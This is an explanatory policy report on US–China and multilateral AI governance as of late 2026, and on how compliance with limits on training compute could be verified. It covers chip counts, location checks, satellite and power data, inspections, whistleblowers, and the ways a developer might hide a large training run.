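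Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. Even the first would let an officer approve an AI system's recommendations without checking them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work in practice.

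A fourth meeting in 2026 is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

### Wider forums

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together once a year. Neither body deals with military AI or has any power over developers. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026.

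The United States objects to global governance of AI, not just to the panel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Washington is more willing to deal directly with China than to accept rules from an international body.

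China takes the opposite position in public. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a year before its launch. Its main appeal is that it offers countries that cannot build frontier models access to technology and training. That could give Beijing influence over standards and customers, but without the United States, the organization cannot settle the AI race between the two countries.

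The United States and its allies cooperate mainly on testing. Ten members formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested models together in several languages and compared methods for evaluating agents. CAISI and its British counterpart went further by jointly testing Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. China does not belong to the network, and the network does not require developers to submit models.

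Britain wants a broader agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first proposed to act as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

Burnham had just received a letter from UK AISI reporting evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

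EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, to cover people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety testing. The compact's advantage over the allied network is that the G20 includes China and Russia. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Washington could weaken the text or refuse to sign.

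| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it offers | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Talks and warnings | Political promises |
| UN panel and dialogue | UN members and 40 experts | Evidence and discussion | Nothing on developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, led by China | Technology and cooperation | No limits on American developers |
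| Network of AI institutes | Ten members, including the US and EU | Joint tests and methods | Nothing; testing is voluntary |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Human control, reports and checks | Still a proposal |

### Export controls at the negotiating table

Washington could offer to relax its chip controls, by licensing chips or rented computing, if Beijing declared its largest data centres and let inspectors visit them. But the offer has to be something China wants. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200, and Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for it. Access to large foreign data centres might appeal more, since Chinese developers were renting them heavily before the November rule.

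Beijing went into the May summit hoping to prevent new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). If China agrees to safety talks partly to avoid new controls, each new control gives it a reason to stop cooperating. American officials who want to protect the talks may delay controls they think necessary.

The events of November suggest that controls need not end the talks. Washington restricted remote access to chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still reached their agreement on military AI. But that agreement required little of either side, so it is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept inspectors while losing access to computing.

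Rhodium Group notes that people who want to slow frontier AI development for safety often want tighter export controls first, so that China slows down too. Chinese negotiators could see this as a demand to accept permanent inferiority. Controls also push China towards domestic chips, which foreign companies do not sell, service or count. A policy that keeps China behind today could therefore make a later agreement harder to check.

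### What a large training run leaves to find

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments may refuse an agreement if they cannot tell whether others are keeping it. Model weights and code are easy to hide, so most proposals for checking compliance start with AI chips.

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with 10²⁶ operations or more without outside safety tests. A developer tries to do it secretly in 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

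10²⁶ ÷ 7.8 million ≈ 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Developers rarely get the full speed because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, each manages about 3.96 × 10¹⁴, so the developer needs:

1.29 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 32,500 H100s

With servers, networking and cooling, an H100 uses around 1.5 kilowatts, so the site would draw about 49 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. It would need large cooling equipment, a strong grid connection and many deliveries. About 14,300 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips could do the same work with perhaps 30 megawatts, but that would still require a substantial industrial site.

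**Chip counts.** Few factories make advanced chips or the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors could compare factory output with sales, customs records and serial numbers in data centres. For chips already in China, the uncertainty in the count is larger than the number of chips needed for the training run inspectors would be looking for. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites would probably be enough for such a run. Counting would work better for new chips if China also let inspectors into the factories that make Huawei's chips.

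**Location checks.** A chip can carry a secret key and use it to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time t between question and answer limits the distance d:

d ≤ 200 km per millisecond × t ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. The owner could, however, extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the server, so the chip needs protection against tampering.

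In late 2025, Nvidia built optional software to track the location of its chips. China may resist such software, since its regulators summoned the company that July over suspected back doors in the H20 chip. Location checks also can't show what a chip is being used for, so a chip in a declared data centre could still take part in a forbidden training run.

**Power and satellite data.** Analysts can estimate a data centre's size from its cooling units, substations and construction, as Epoch AI does for many large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of capacity, more than twice what the example requires. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, the centre could finish the run in about 36 days.

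It is hard to tell training from chatbot use in satellite images, however. Large training runs can cause sharp swings in electricity demand as thousands of chips start and stop together, so an electricity meter might help identify them. An operator could hide the swings by using batteries or giving idle chips meaningless work.

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers and examine the cables between groups of servers. They could also confirm that a site has no high-speed connection to another one. Nuclear inspectors do comparable work when they count fuel and seal containers. But a uranium store changes slowly, while an operator can change a data centre's task in minutes, so inspectors would need to visit frequently or monitor the site permanently. Companies would worry about espionage.

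In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep records of its data, code and intermediate weights. Inspectors would later pick some of the fingerprints, and the developer would have to show that each came from a declared training run, partly by repeating short stretches of the training.

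Random sampling makes this cheaper. If 32,500 of a country's million declared chips took part in the forbidden run and inspectors examined 100 at random, their chance of choosing at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0325)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

That result assumes that the records are genuine and that the run used declared chips. Inspectors would find nothing if it used undeclared ones.

Researchers have also made progress on checking which model a server is running. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues repeat part of a model's work with the same random settings and compare the output. They needed about 300 tokens of output to detect a model that had been secretly compressed to 4 bits. A government could use such a test to confirm that chips declared for serving customers were running the declared model. The inspector needs a trusted copy of that model, which again raises the problem of secrecy.

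Good verification would show that a developer had kept within the limit without revealing how capable its model was. That secrecy matters for safety as well as for commercial reasons, because in the race model, learning that a rival is close can make a team less careful.

**Whistleblowers.** A large training run needs engineers, electricians, managers and suppliers, any of whom might report it. An informant can also explain what a building is for, which inspectors cannot learn from a satellite image. But a Chinese engineer who contacted a foreign government would risk prosecution for espionage. California's protections for employees who report certain dangers to American authorities do not cover giving secrets to Beijing. An agreement would need its own reporting office and a promise by both governments not to punish people who use it.

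No single method of checking compliance with an AI agreement is reliable enough. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They warn that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

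### What could escape

A developer can make the run less visible by taking longer or using more sites:

| Plan for 10²⁶ operations | H100s per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| One site for 90 days | 32,500 | 49 megawatts |
| One site for a year | 8,000 | 12 megawatts |
| Ten sites for 90 days | 3,250 | 5 megawatts |
| Ten sites for a year | 800 | 1.2 megawatts |

A site that draws 5 megawatts could be a factory or an ordinary commercial data centre, but sites that train a model together must exchange results. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Ordinary training synchronises chips every few seconds, so it would be very slow over such a connection.

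Other training methods need less communication. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that small models trained with a method called DiLoCo could learn about as well when groups of chips communicated 500 times less. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents, using around 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the number in the example. Splitting a frontier run is therefore plausible but probably slower and harder to manage, and investigators could also look for heavy traffic between the sites.

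Post-training is harder to detect. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which 64 H100s could finish in under three days. Post-training can still make a model much more capable. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on a test of building exploits, without a new base model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, can use much more computing, but most of that work consists of separate attempts that a developer can spread over many sites fairly easily.

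A fixed limit on computing also becomes less effective as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. About 4,000 H100 chips could perform that many operations in 90 days.

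Governments could set a much lower limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. A 90-day run of that size needs only about 325 H100s and half a megawatt of power. Satellites would be of little use in detecting such a run, so the draft relies on registering even small groups of chips. This would intrude on universities and ordinary companies as well as frontier laboratories.

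Inspections of large data centres would miss almost all use of copied weights. Someone can run a compressed GLM-5.3 on one server of eight H200s, which no such inspection would find. The same is true of a closed model once its weights have been stolen. An agreement would have to require developers to test their models and store the weights securely before the weights are released or stolen.

### What is ready in December 2026

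| Method | Ready now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power estimates | Yes, for large sites | They do not show what the chips compute |
| Counting new chips | Partly | China would have to open its own factories |
| Location checks | For some Nvidia chips | Older and Chinese chips, and Beijing's distrust |
| Visits to declared data centres | Technically yes | No government has agreed to them |
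| Proof of what chips computed | No | Security, secrecy and large-scale testing |
| Whistleblower channels | Only within some countries | No protection for reports across borders |

The easiest agreement to check would require both governments to declare every data centre above, say, 30 megawatts. Each could compare the other's list with satellite images, and inspectors could then visit a few civilian sites. This would make a large undeclared centre harder to hide and give inspectors experience before they had to enforce anything stricter, but it would not prove that a declared centre obeyed a training limit.

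Military sites would be the hardest to include in an agreement. The Pentagon and the PLA are unlikely to show each other which chips they use or what they run on them. If they refuse, a government could move a forbidden run to a military base. Satellites might reveal a 49-megawatt data centre there, but the other side would still have to ask what it was for and decide whether to believe the answer.
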